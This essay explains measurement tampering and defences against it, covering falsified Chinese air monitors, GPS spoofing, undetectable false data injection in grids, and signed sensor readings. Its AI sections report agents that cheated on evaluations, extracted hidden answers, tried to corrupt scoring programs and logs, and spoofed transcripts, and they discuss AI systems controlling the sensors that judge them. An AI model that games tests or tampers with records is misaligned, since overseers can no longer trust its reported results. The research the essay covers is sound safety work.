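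The economists Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu studied the effect in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022). Cities switched to automatic monitoring on different dates, so the researchers could compare reported pollution just before and after each switch. Reported concentrations of PM10, particles up to a hundredth of a millimetre across, immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher. Satellite measurements showed no matching jump in actual pollution. If the automatic figures are right, the earlier reports had given only about 74 per cent of the true level.

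New machines might read higher than old ones, and satellite data can't rule that out. But the gap was larger in cities where the air had been dirtier and in cities where people were poorer. An instrument effect could vary a little with conditions, but this pattern is easier to explain if the cities with the most to hide falsified their readings more. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after automation, which suggests that residents had been buying too little protection because they trusted the false reports.

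In this case, automation made the reported measurements more trustworthy, because local staff no longer handled the numbers and so couldn't choose which ones to send.

In early 2016, environmental protection officials in Xi'an's Chang'an district needed better readings from an air monitoring station that belonged to the national network. The head of the local monitoring office had kept a key when the station moved to a new site and had memorised the password for its computer. He and his colleagues went in several times and stuffed cotton yarn into the sampling inlet to filter the air before the instrument analysed it. The monitor sent its readings of the filtered air to the national centre every hour.

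The national centre caught them in March, when a routine review of the data showed that the station's values were clearly too low. Two of the group had deleted the recordings from the station's surveillance cameras. Cameras make tampering more likely to be caught only if the people being recorded can't delete the footage. In 2017 a court in Xi'an sentenced five people to between 15 and 22 months in prison over the tampering at the Chang'an station. China's Supreme People's Court later published the case as a guide for other judges.

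The court convicted the five of damaging a computer information system, even though the cotton never touched the computer's program or its stored data. Météo-France's complaint about a heated thermometer likewise alleges tampering with a data-processing system. Lawyers in both countries thus had to apply laws about computers to physical interference. They had good reason to, because tampering with the air that reaches a sensor makes the computer produce false data, just as hacking the computer would. But an engineer who looks for the fault in the software will not find one.

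The two Chinese cases suggest that automation can stop people from changing a number after the instrument has produced it, but not from changing what goes into the instrument. Once people can't edit the readings, anyone who still wants a better number has more reason to tamper with the input. That is usually riskier, because someone has to go to the station, and it may be hard to repeat at hundreds of sites. Greenstone and colleagues found a large and lasting improvement nationally, so the occasional blocked inlet doesn't seem to have undone it.

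### False positions for aircraft

The cheaters in Xi'an had to enter a building, but someone can interfere with satellite navigation from many kilometres away because the receiver's only contact with the satellites is by radio.

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time of transmission. A receiver uses the signal's travel time to calculate its distance from each satellite. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so small timing errors cause large distance errors. The receiver must solve for four unknowns (its three position coordinates and the error in its own clock), so it needs at least four satellites.

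Satellite navigation signals are extremely weak when they reach the Earth. Jamming drowns them out with radio noise, and the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with stronger imitations, and the receiver may keep reporting a wrong position, which is much harder for a pilot to notice. Because the format of ordinary civilian GPS signals is public, any manufacturer can build a receiver, but others can also build a transmitter that imitates a satellite. Cryptographically signed signals can make this harder.

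The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, said in February 2025 that the rate of spoofing incidents in its data had risen by 500 per cent from 2023 to 2024, and the rate of all satellite-navigation interference by 175 per cent. In June 2025 IATA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reported that cases of aircraft losing the GPS signal had increased by 220 per cent between 2021 and 2024. A loss of signal usually indicates jamming, so that increase is weak evidence about spoofing.

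Percentages like these can look alarming when the starting number was small, and crews may also have become better at reporting. A count of flights is more informative. Countries around the Baltic Sea told the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, that jamming or spoofing had affected nearly 123,000 flights in their region in the first four months of 2025, about 1,000 a day. The great majority of these flights will have landed without trouble, because airliners also carry inertial systems, which track position from the aircraft's own motion, and can use radio beacons on the ground.

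Spoofing can still do harm after the aircraft has left the affected area. The system that warns pilots of high ground compares the aircraft's position with a stored map, so a false position can trigger a warning to pull up over flat country or open sea. Pilots who have had several false warnings may hesitate at a real one. The false signal can also give the wrong time to other equipment on board that relies on the same receiver.

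Much of the interference comes from in and around war zones, where armed forces want to mislead drones and missiles. Airliners are mostly not the intended targets. Under the formula used for Paris, the gain is military and the penalty is close to zero, so fines and cameras will deter almost nobody. Airliners therefore have to rely on their other instruments for protection.

A modern receiver can usually pick up signals from more than four satellites, and it uses the extra ones to check the rest. If one satellite's clock fails, the distance calculated from its signal won't fit the position calculated from the others, and the receiver can exclude it. This check works well for faults that affect one satellite. But a spoofer who imitates every satellite can choose a false position and calculate the signals the aircraft would receive there. Those signals will be consistent with each other, so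 they can pass the check.

### Why consistent readings can all be false

Power grids use the same kind of check, and the mathematics shows exactly what it misses. The operators of a grid can't measure everything directly, so they estimate its condition from a large number of meter readings. In a simplified form, the relationship is

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where *x* is the list of unknown quantities, *z* is the list of meter readings, *e* is the list of small meter errors, and *H* is a table that gives the readings one should expect for any *x*. The operators have more meters than unknowns, so the readings partly repeat each other. A program finds the *x* that fits them best and then looks at the residuals, the differences between the actual readings and those that the best-fitting *x* would produce. Large residuals indicate a bad meter.

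Suppose a substation supplies two towns through wires that lose no power. One meter measures the power going to the first town, *x*, another measures the power going to the second, *y*, and a third measures the total, *x* + *y*. Three readings of two unknowns allow one check, which is that the third reading should equal the sum of the first two, within the meters' errors.

The true values are 40 and 60 megawatts (MW), and each meter has a standard uncertainty of 1 MW. The total reading will then typically differ from the sum of the other two by about √3, or 1.7 MW. The table shows one unaltered set of readings and three altered ones.

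| | First town | Second town | Total | Total minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest readings | 40.5 | 59.2 | 100.9 | 1.2 |
| First meter raised by 10 | 50.5 | 59.2 | 100.9 | −8.8 |
| First meter and total raised by 10 | 50.5 | 59.2 | 110.9 | 1.2 |
| First meter raised by 10, second lowered by 10 | 50.5 | 49.2 | 100.9 | 1.2 |

An attacker who alters only the first meter produces a mismatch five times the typical size. The operators would notice it, but with a single check they couldn't tell which of the three meters was wrong. An attacker who raises both the first meter's reading and the total by 10 MW produces exactly the same mismatch as the unaltered readings. The operators would then believe that the first town was using that much more power than it was, with as much confidence as before.

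The general rule is that an error of the form *Hc* leaves the check unchanged, where *c* is any false change in the unknowns. In the third row of the table, *c* is an extra 10 MW for the first town and nothing for the second. The readings become

*z* + *Hc* = *H*(*x* + *c*) + *e*

which is just what honest meters would have shown if the true state had been *x* + *c*. The best-fitting estimate moves by exactly *c*, and the residuals don't change at all. It makes no difference how strict the operators are about residuals, because an alarm that ignored the honest readings will ignore these as well. Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter set out this weakness for power grids in 2009, in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*.

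Such an attack is harder on a real grid than in the simplified equations. The attacker has to know *H*, which depends on how the grid is connected and changes when operators open or close a line. Real grids also follow more complicated equations, so an error calculated from the simplified ones may be detectable. And the attacker needs control of enough meters, which could be a great many if each quantity affects a large part of the network. There doesn't seem to be a publicly confirmed case on a working grid.

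Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to the industrial-security analyst Ralph Langner, one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop while it interfered with the pressure in the centrifuges. The program didn't need to calculate false values that were consistent with one another, because it was replaying real readings taken at the same time. The small random errors in real readings never repeat exactly, so the loop could be detected, but only if someone thought to check for repetition.

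The three-meter example also shows which defences work. If the operators make only the total tamper-proof, an attacker can still shift 10 MW from one town to the other, as in the last row of the table. If they protect any two of the three meters, the attacker can't produce a consistent false set, because the two protected readings determine both *x* and *y*, and a false third reading will conflict with them. On a larger grid, operators must also be able to work out every unknown from the protected meters alone. Adding unprotected meters can make an attack more work, but an attacker who can alter those too can still make all the readings agree.

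The Paris spikes stood out because someone apparently heated only one thermometer. If readings at every station in the area had risen by 4 °C over the same 12 minutes, a program that compared them would have reported a warm evening, although people outdoors could have contradicted it.

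## When AI systems run the sensors that judge them

In 2021 Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, wrote a short story about a society in which AI systems run most of the economy and also run the instruments that show people how well those systems are doing. People in this society can no longer tell from their own experience when a reading is false.

The story begins with a boom in which AI systems design factories, manage investments, procure weapons and build more AI systems. People can no longer follow how the work gets done, so they judge it by whether money arrives in their accounts and whether their cities survive war games. The early failures are crude. A financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. In one war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city because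 they can corrupt the messages sent from it.

People respond by adding checks. When someone corrects an audit, training uses the corrected figures and adds a large penalty. If someone tampers with the link to one camera, a hundred other cameras can record it. These checks work until the sensors, auditors and rules become too complicated for people to understand. Then machines sabotage sensors, replace the records with favorable ones and stop anyone who tries to intervene, and none of it appears in any report.

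The argument behind the story has five premises:

1. People come to judge the work of AI systems by its results, because they can't follow how the systems do it.
2. People learn about the results from sensors.
3. AI systems build, connect and interpret those sensors.
4. Training rewards AI systems when nobody reports trouble.
5. People can select new sensors only by using what they already measure.

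Together, these lead to a failure that doesn't appear in any report. The AI systems in the story can cause it without a secret plan, by continuing to do what training rewarded, which was making things look good to people with many sensors. Eventually, the easiest way to do that is to control the sensors.

Christiano wrote that this story assumes a harder technical problem, a more competent society and a worse outcome than he expects, and he guessed that it lies at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each of those three scales. Multiplying these figures would not give the story's probability, because the scales are related and a percentile shows how extreme a case is, not how likely. In a discussion of a similar scenario, he said his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe. He also thought that most ways of corrupting sensors would leave hints along the way that a weaker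 AI system could recognise, though he expected this protection to fail eventually.

### What people can check for themselves

Judging an AI system by its results is often sensible. A road authority that can't follow how a neural network makes its forecast can still compare the forecast with the next morning's temperature. This becomes a problem only if AI systems also control every way the authority could learn that temperature.

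An obvious objection is that people can go and look. Suppose a share *f* of automated sites send false reports and inspectors visit *n* sites at random. The chance that they find at least one false report is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1 per cent of sites report falsely, 300 visits give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. That chance is almost the same for ten thousand sites as for ten million, so a fairly small team of inspectors could detect widespread deception even in a huge automated economy.

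Christiano replies that the inspectors may not understand what they see. In the story, people who take a factory apart find large numbers of robots and components they can't make sense of. They can follow a part along the supply chain without learning what it is for. This is a good reply when the question is whether a factory could make weapons, but a much weaker one when it is whether a road is frozen or a warehouse is empty. Many of the facts institutions act on are of that simpler kind.

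The formula also requires the inspectors to be independent of the AI system they're inspecting. If that system chooses the sites, books the transport and supplies the test equipment, the visits aren't random and the equipment may repeat the false report.

### Auditors who gain from finding faults

The premise that AI systems build, connect and interpret the sensors is only partly true today. Programs already screen weather observations and estimate visibility from camera images. But people still install most instruments, and somebody can usually walk up to one and read it.

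Even if AI systems did all three jobs, they would not necessarily cooperate. An AI auditor rewarded for each fraud it exposed would have a reason to report a corrupted camera. Opposed incentives already work among people, as when China's national monitoring centre caught the officials in Xi'an.

Christiano agreed that AI systems would compete with each other and that people would train some of them to explain risks. He thought this would stop any plan whose harm people could recognise once it was explained, leaving only plans whose harm nobody could demonstrate to a person. In the story, some auditors always find no problems, while others, trained to be sceptical, always warn of a problem that they can't show in terms people understand.

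Such warnings are worthless however clever the auditor is, because an alarm is informative only if it is more likely when there is a problem than when there isn't. Suppose an official thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a factory's reports are false. If the auditor raises the alarm 95 per cent of the time whether or not the reports are false, the official's estimate should stay at 2 per cent. If the auditor raised it 95 per cent of the time when reports were false and only 5 per cent of the time when they were true, an alarm should raise the estimate to about 28 per cent.

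Rival auditors help most when someone can test their claims against known cases, or when they can point to something a person can verify. An auditor that reports that a warehouse is empty can be useful however it reached that conclusion, because a person can go and check. The dispute with Christiano is mainly about how many important problems would still have such a simple, visible sign.

### A diamond in a vault

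Another objection is that AI systems might not aim at good reports. Developers train language models partly on what people have written, and a model could learn from this to describe the world as it is. In his notes on the story, Christiano considered other outcomes of training, including AI systems that behave well in training only to gain power later. He thought those would usually cause trouble sooner. That doesn't answer someone who expects training to produce an honest system, though that person still has the harder problem of making sure it does.

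*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. A building full of sensors and machinery protects a diamond, and an AI system operates the machinery. A learned model predicts what a camera would show after each possible sequence of actions. People rate the predicted pictures, and the system carries out a sequence whose picture they would rate highly. Many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond.

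A search of this kind can find tampering without any intention to cheat. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 plans would really protect the diamond and 1 in 1,000 would only fool the camera. Then 10 out of every 11 plans that produce a good picture involve tampering. If a detector removed 90 per cent of the tampering plans and no honest ones, half of the remaining good-looking plans would still involve tampering. Removing 99 per cent would reduce that share to 1 in 11. But if the thieves improved and only 1 in 100,000 plans really worked, the share would rise back to half. These numbers are invented, but in general, the harder the real task is compared with faking it, the better the detector has to be.

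The predictor seems to contain the missing information. If it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, something in its calculations must reflect what happened to the camera. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered adding a "reporter", a part that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions. Developers would train it on simple cases, in which people know whether the diamond is there, and hope that it also gave true answers in complicated ones.

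Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. One translates the predictor's calculations into an honest answer. The other predicts what a person who saw the video and the list of actions would believe and reports that. They give the same answers when people judge correctly but differ when the camera fools people, which is when the answer matters. If people mislabel some of the simple cases, training favours the second reporter, because it reproduces their mistakes.

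*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that answers questions about the weather using a station's reports. One day the wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" whatever the weather. If developers reward answers that match the report, "no wind" still earns the most reward. If they check the answers against a second station, a capable system that has learned about the jam will estimate the wind from the other readings or from what is usual. The second station helps because its reading doesn't depend on the broken gauge.

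But nobody has a second station for every question, and Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that depends only on an AI system's behaviour can guarantee an honest one, even if every piece of feedback is correct. If the two reporters give identical answers in training, a method that uses only answers must treat them identically, so it can't ensure that the honest one emerges. The theorem is narrower than the paper's title. It doesn't show that training will usually produce a dishonest system, and it leaves room for methods that also examine a system's internal calculations.

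### More cameras, and a test for prime numbers

Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools them all. They also dislike having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it. People could keep some sensors secret from the predictor and use them only to label the training cases. That would catch more tampering during training, but the reporter might then learn to predict what people would say after seeing the extra sensors' data.

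The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses pairs of situations with identical camera pictures. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera and stolen it. A reporter that only imitates a person must give the same answer in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers respond to the difference. This rules out pure imitation but doesn't by itself ensure honesty, because an answer could change with some other detail that happens to differ between the two situations.

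All these methods assume that the predictor's calculations differ in a usable way depending on whether the diamond is safe or the camera is showing a false image. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses Fermat's test for prime numbers to explain how this assumption could fail. The test checks whether *a*^*n* leaves a remainder of *a* when divided by *n*, where *a* is smaller than *n*. Every prime passes, but most other numbers fail. For example, when *n* = 15 and *a* = 2, the remainder is 8 rather than 2.

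The number 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, so it isn't prime, but it passes the test for every *a* because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, the numbers one below its three factors. In the analogy, a prime is a safe diamond, 561 is a deceived camera, and passing the test is a good picture. Someone who searches for numbers that pass and also have a property that is rare among primes may end up with numbers like 561. Looking harder at the test result won't distinguish these numbers from primes, because both pass.

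Better tests for primes exist. For example, dividing 2^280 by 561 leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, 2^140 would then have to leave either 1 or 560, but it leaves 67, so 561 isn't prime. Fermat's test gives no obvious way to find this better test, and mathematicians had Fermat's test for many years before they found efficient tests without its flaw in the 1970s. An AI system might similarly learn to predict camera images very well without learning anything that distinguishes real safety from tampering. If so, even an honest reporter couldn't tell the two apart, and researchers couldn't find the answer by examining the system's calculations.

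This is possible but unproven. The post's author knew of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms produce the same result and no efficient test can tell them apart. Even so, the author guessed that the chance of a general rule that would make sensor tampering detectable was only about 20 per cent.

### Experiments on measurement tampering

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an easier goal than getting honest answers to every question. A detector would check only whether the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera for the usual reason, which is that the diamond is there.

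Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built the first experiments designed to exploit this idea. They studied measurement tampering, in which an AI system makes its measurements look good instead of achieving what they are meant to measure. For Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, the task was to separate real successes from fake ones when every measurement reports success. They made four sets of examples:

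- **The vault.** Short computer programs put a "diamond" in a list and let a robber and a protector act on it. Three measurements check the hardness and shine of what is left and whether the printed list contains the word "Diamond". A program can fool the last one by rewriting the print function.
- **Stories.** GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote stories about an AI system with a profit target. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transaction records. In some stories the AI system forges the website.
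- **Altered texts.** A model changes a text according to a list of conditions. The detector has to work out whether the last condition applied, although other conditions can cause similar changes.
- **Program correctness.** The measurements are the results of test cases. A program that should add two numbers but only doubles the first will pass if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

The detector learned from two groups of examples. In a small group of simple examples, the measurements always matched the truth. In a larger group of harder examples, they sometimes didn't, and the researchers did not label which ones were wrong. The detector therefore had no examples labeled as tampering to learn from, and a real overseer might not have any either.

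Most of the methods began with a language model that had learned to predict the measurements, then searched its internal calculations for signs of the truth. One method used failed tampering attempts, which leave a contradiction when they fake two measurements but miss the third. The researchers trained a detector to recognise these contradictions, then applied it to cases where all the measurements looked good. Another method removed the part of the model's internal representation that tracked whether all measurements were good. The researchers hoped that a detector trained on the rest would have to rely on whether the diamond was really there.

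The researchers scored each method by how often it ranked a real success above a fake one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. They compared each method with simple methods and with a detector trained on the true answers. On the vault examples, four methods beat the simple ones. According to one passage in the paper, all four fell well short of the trained detector, but according to the summary and discussion, they came close to it.

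The other results were weaker. On the stories, the method that looked for contradictions did best but was far from perfect. It also beat the simple methods on the altered texts, but came nowhere near the detector trained on the truth. On program correctness, nothing beat the simple methods. Roger and colleagues suspected that the results were weaker partly because the last two sets contained no failed tampering. The examples were fixed in advance, so no AI system was trying to avoid detection. The researchers expected their methods to fail seriously in some important cases.

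Later scores on these four sets are hard to find, so it's unclear how much detection has improved. Related work is somewhat encouraging. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name Bob appeared in a question. Simple detectors applied to the models' internal calculations could usually still recover the right answer. But the researchers had planted these errors themselves, and planted errors are easier to study than deception a system finds on its own.

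*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes another way to use what a model has learned. It cites evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct. Developers would train a model under overseers of varying quality, telling it the quality each time, and then ask the deployed model for the behaviour an ideal overseer would reward. This might produce more honest answers, but only if the model correctly extends the pattern beyond the best overseer it had in training. The vault example raises a similar problem, because its two reporters differ only in cases that people cannot check.

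### AI agents that cheat on tests

AI models now also tamper with measurements in tests that weren't built to study tampering. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier AI models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods as cheating, and the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

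Counting cheating as failure gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. The software had recorded scores as usual, but the estimate depended almost entirely on which scores people accepted, and METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

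A larger incident followed in July, when agents running on OpenAI's models were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A summary by one of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), reports that the agents found a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

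noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the investigators inferred the agents were trying to learn how the scoring program worked. It also reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Investigators normally use transcripts to find out what an agent did, so the spoofing is close to what the fourth premise predicts, which is that a system under pressure to score well interferes with the record of its own behaviour.

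What the agents did is still far from controlling physical sensors. The scoring program and the logs were software, and no account of the incident describes agents altering a thermometer or a camera. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and people used such records to reconstruct events within weeks. In Christiano's story, by contrast, the tampering has to succeed across instruments with many owners and leave no trace.

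An agent that can alter logs is closer to being able to alter stored readings than to being able to alter instruments. It could in principle change a database of temperatures without touching a thermometer. A technician could then expose the false record by reading the thermometer on site. If the agent also controlled the station's logger, the technician would need to bring a separate instrument.

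METR found the results of its June test partly reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly open, and OpenAI had found and shared incidents of its own, so METR thought it likely that people would also have detected more dangerous tendencies. One practice METR credited was OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its written reasoning. Such training would have put pressure on the model to hide its intentions, so avoiding it is a way to weaken the fourth premise today.

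METR says it could become more concerned if later models show far fewer faults, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. A low count of incidents could mean that the models behave well or that they hide their faults, and outsiders can't tell which without deep access to the company's systems. One condition of METR's access was that OpenAI had to approve the June post before publication. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

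### Choosing new sensors

The premise about new sensors is harder to test than the one about training. Christiano argues that an AI system can improve a sensor only by some standard that people already have. People might approve a new camera network because it agrees with the old cameras and predicts what they will show. If both miss the same kind of tampering, their agreement won't reveal it. People have to think of a new kind of failure before they can find it, and in the story they do this far too slowly.

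This premise is too strong as a general claim about measurement. Laboratories can check a new thermometer against a freezing point, which doesn't depend on any trained system or earlier sensor. Physics provides similar references for mass, time and length. No such reference exists for the claim that a factory is harmless, so the premise is much more plausible for judgements about purpose and safety than for physical quantities.

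In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center also considers making tampering harder than the real task. People could install many redundant sensors, pay teams to attack them, and use other AI systems to find weaknesses. They could then compare the recorded actions and readings and reject any plan that looked suspicious, even if this meant rejecting some good ones, so they wouldn't need a sensor that always recognises a robot rebellion.

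The post gives two reasons for not relying on this. First, if a predictor takes a "sensor reading" to be whatever number ends up in a data centre, an AI system that seized the data centre could erase all the evidence, however well people had protected the cameras. Second, the most capable systems might still favour tampering, with only the defences to stop them. One mistaken assumption or outside shock could then be enough to let them tamper.

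Slower change would make all these defences easier to build. Suppose inspectors can study 1,000 automated factories a year, and there are 1,000 to begin with. After five years, they can study about 3 per cent of the factories if the number has doubled every year, or half if it has doubled only once. A random 3 per cent is plenty for finding simple, widespread fraud, as the inspection formula shows. Slower growth would mainly give inspectors time to understand new kinds of factory before they become common.

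Christiano guessed that roughly 3 to 30 years would pass between the world becoming noticeably strange and runaway technological change. His story is set near the short end of that range, which felt a bit fast to him. He thought a slower change would be significantly less frightening, mostly because people would have more time to solve the problems. But the extra time would help only if people used it, and an institution that dismissed its inspectors in the first year would gain little from another twenty years.

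### Losing influence while the sensors work

Christiano's scenario depends on false readings, but Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if every reading is accurate and no AI system deceives anyone or seeks power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems gradually take over these roles, the institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. People who lose influence in one area can also lose it in another, for example when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to shape the law.

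An inspector with an independent thermometer could expose the failure in Christiano's story, at least in its early stages, but might find nothing wrong under gradual disempowerment. Every air-quality monitor in a city could be accurate, and residents could read the figures and complain, without anybody in power needing to act. The readings would still depend on the state of the air and have a known error, but they could no longer change a decision.

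This is also a scenario, and it is open to dispute. People might keep their influence through votes, property and law after most of them had stopped working, as many pensioners do now. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work. If they are right, measurement could suffer too. Governments pay for air monitors partly because the people who breathe the air also vote and pay taxes. A government that drew most of its revenue from automated companies would have less reason to repair the monitors.

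## Proving where a reading came from

An AI agent that can write to a weather database can change a stored 1.2 °C to 3.2 °C, and the file will still look normal. If the station's logger had signed the reading, anyone who checked the signature would find that it no longer matched. Signing reduces the number of places where a reading could have gone wrong unnoticed, but it can't prevent the change or correct a reading that was wrong from the start.

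### From a secret key to a certificate

Suppose the road authority's weather station signs each reading, and the program that sends out the salt trucks checks the signature before it acts. The logger creates a record: station 14, 6 January, 05:00, 1.2 °C, reading number 8,114. It then calculates a hash, a number of fixed length that depends on every character in the record. SHA-256, a common method, always gives 256 binary digits, and nobody has found two different records that share a hash. The hash alone gives little protection, because anyone who changes the record can calculate a new hash to match.

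The logger therefore combines the hash with a secret key. RSA, one widely used method, does this with remainders. In a toy version, the key comes from two prime numbers, 5 and 11. The maker publishes their product, 55, and the number 3, and the logger keeps the number 27 secret. (The 3 and the 27 belong together because 3 × 27 = 81 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 × 10, and 4 and 10 are one less than the two primes.) If the hash is 9, the logger calculates

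9^27 mod 55 = 4

and attaches the 4 as its signature. ("Mod 55" means the remainder after dividing by 55.) The road authority calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves 9 when divided by 55. That matches the hash, so the record passes. Had someone changed the record so that its hash became 12, the check would fail. In the toy version anyone could work out the 27 by splitting 55 into its factors, but real keys use products of more than 600 digits, which nobody has a practical way to split.

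The road authority now knows that whoever holds the secret key signed exactly this record. To find out who that is, it needs a certificate, which is a statement by the logger's maker, signed with the maker's own key, that the public key belongs to a particular device. Another organisation may have certified the maker's key in turn, and so on up to a key that the road authority already trusts. If every signature in the chain is valid, the road authority has the maker's assurance that this key belongs to the logger with this serial number. The certificate doesn't show where the logger is, so it could be in a heated shed instead of beside the bridge.

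Unlike a chain of calibrations, a chain of certificates doesn't require anybody to compare the thermometer with anything.

The time in the record comes from the logger's own clock, which may be wrong. A separate timestamping service can sign the hash together with the time on its own clock, which shows that the record existed by then. To rule out an old record, the road authority can send the logger a fresh random number to include in its next record. The logger can't have signed that record before the number arrived. A gap in the reading numbers shows that a record is missing, and a repeat shows that one was received twice.

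Keys can leak, so makers need a way to revoke, or cancel, certificates. If a road authority checks a certificate and finds it hasn't been revoked, it learns only that nobody has reported a problem with the key, which could still have been stolen without anyone noticing.

### What attestation adds

Everything described so far would also be true of a logger whose software adds two degrees to each reading before signing it. Attestation addresses this possibility with a statement, signed by hardware, about which device and software produced the data.

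In a typical design, a small protected part of the device calculates a hash of each program before it starts. When the road authority asks, that part signs the list of hashes along with a fresh random number. The authority compares the list with the hashes of versions it has approved. A match shows that the logger started with the maker's software, but not whether that software has faults or whether an intruder took it over after it started.

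Engineers have worked on this problem for more than fifteen years, and *SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) reviews the earlier designs. In 2010 Stefan Saroiu and Alec Wolman examined two ways to sign readings with a trusted platform module, a security chip that can hold keys. One used an isolated program to attest to the reading, and the other put the chip in the sensor. Two years later He Liu and colleagues built a version whose attestation covered the sensor's settings as well as its software. The settings matter because a correct program can still produce misleading numbers if someone has changed the sensor's range. Their system could also lock a secret so that a device could recover it only when its sensor readings met a stated condition.

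### Signing closer to the sensor

Data can also be altered before it is signed. *Signing Right Away* (Jang, 2025) reports that in nearly all cameras, raw pixels travel from the image sensor to the processor over a link with no encryption and no check on their origin. Someone who opens the camera can feed video from a computer into that link, and the camera will sign it as its own.

In Jang's design, the sensor and the processor confirm each other's identity before the sensor sends any pictures. The sensor then encrypts each frame, numbers it so that nobody can replay an old one, and adds a tag, a short code calculated from the frame and a secret key. A protected area of the processor, which the ordinary operating system can't read, checks the tag, converts the picture to its final format and signs it. A recipient would then know that the pixels came from a genuine sensor module and that no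 ordinary software had touched them before they were signed.

The protected area also keeps the signing key away from the camera's ordinary software. A forger who has the key can sign fake images without the camera. Jang notes that ElcomSoft, a Russian security firm, extracted signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras in 2010 and 2011.

Jang describes the aim as an unbreakable chain from light to file, but the evidence so far is modest. A prototype needed about ten million clock cycles to calculate the tag for one frame. At 30 frames a second, that is 300 million cycles a second, more than the test chip could manage, so Jang concluded that the job needs dedicated circuits. The rest is mostly a five-stage plan. However, the company Truepic had already built a similar system for phones with Qualcomm chips, which makes the idea less speculative than Jang's evidence alone suggests.

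Noori and Shepherd have a working prototype for a simpler sensor, an accelerometer of the general kind drones use to stay level. Trusted start-up software sets the accelerometer's range and sampling rate, then hands control to a fixed circuit. No software can access the sensor directly until the next reset. The circuit encrypts each reading and adds a tag, so ordinary software can carry the packet but can't read it, and any alteration can be detected. At the other end, a special processor instruction releases the reading only if the tag is correct and the packet's number is higher than that of the last packet accepted.

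In this test, a protected reading reached the processor in 5,191 clock cycles, or 51.9 millionths of a second. Encryption and checking took only 30 of those cycles. Noori and Shepherd tested whether the design rejects altered packets but have not proved mathematically that it is correct.

The tags resemble signatures, but the same secret key makes and verifies them, so anyone able to verify a tag could also forge one. The design protects a drone's control program from other software on the same drone, but it can't prove anything to an insurer after a crash. Packet numbers show the order of readings but not their age, so a hostile program could hold back a genuine reading and deliver it a second late, which might be enough to bring the drone down.

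### What a C2PA record contains

The most widely promoted signing scheme is for photographs. It comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The C2PA standard defines a signed record, called a manifest, that is embedded in a picture or video file.

A manifest contains assertions, which are statements about the image, such as when it was made, what camera or AI system made it, and what edits followed. One assertion is a hash of the image. A claim lists the assertions and the manifests of any earlier images used in this one. The camera or editing program then signs the claim.

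*Origin Lens* (Loth, Conceicao Rosario and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app that checks such files. The app reads the manifest, follows the certificates to a trusted root, and recalculates the hash to see whether the picture has changed. This takes under half a second for a 12-megapixel image. A valid record from a trusted signer appears in green and a mismatch in red. Pictures with no manifest appear in orange, but this is a poor sign of forgery because manifests are easy to remove and most genuine pictures never had one.

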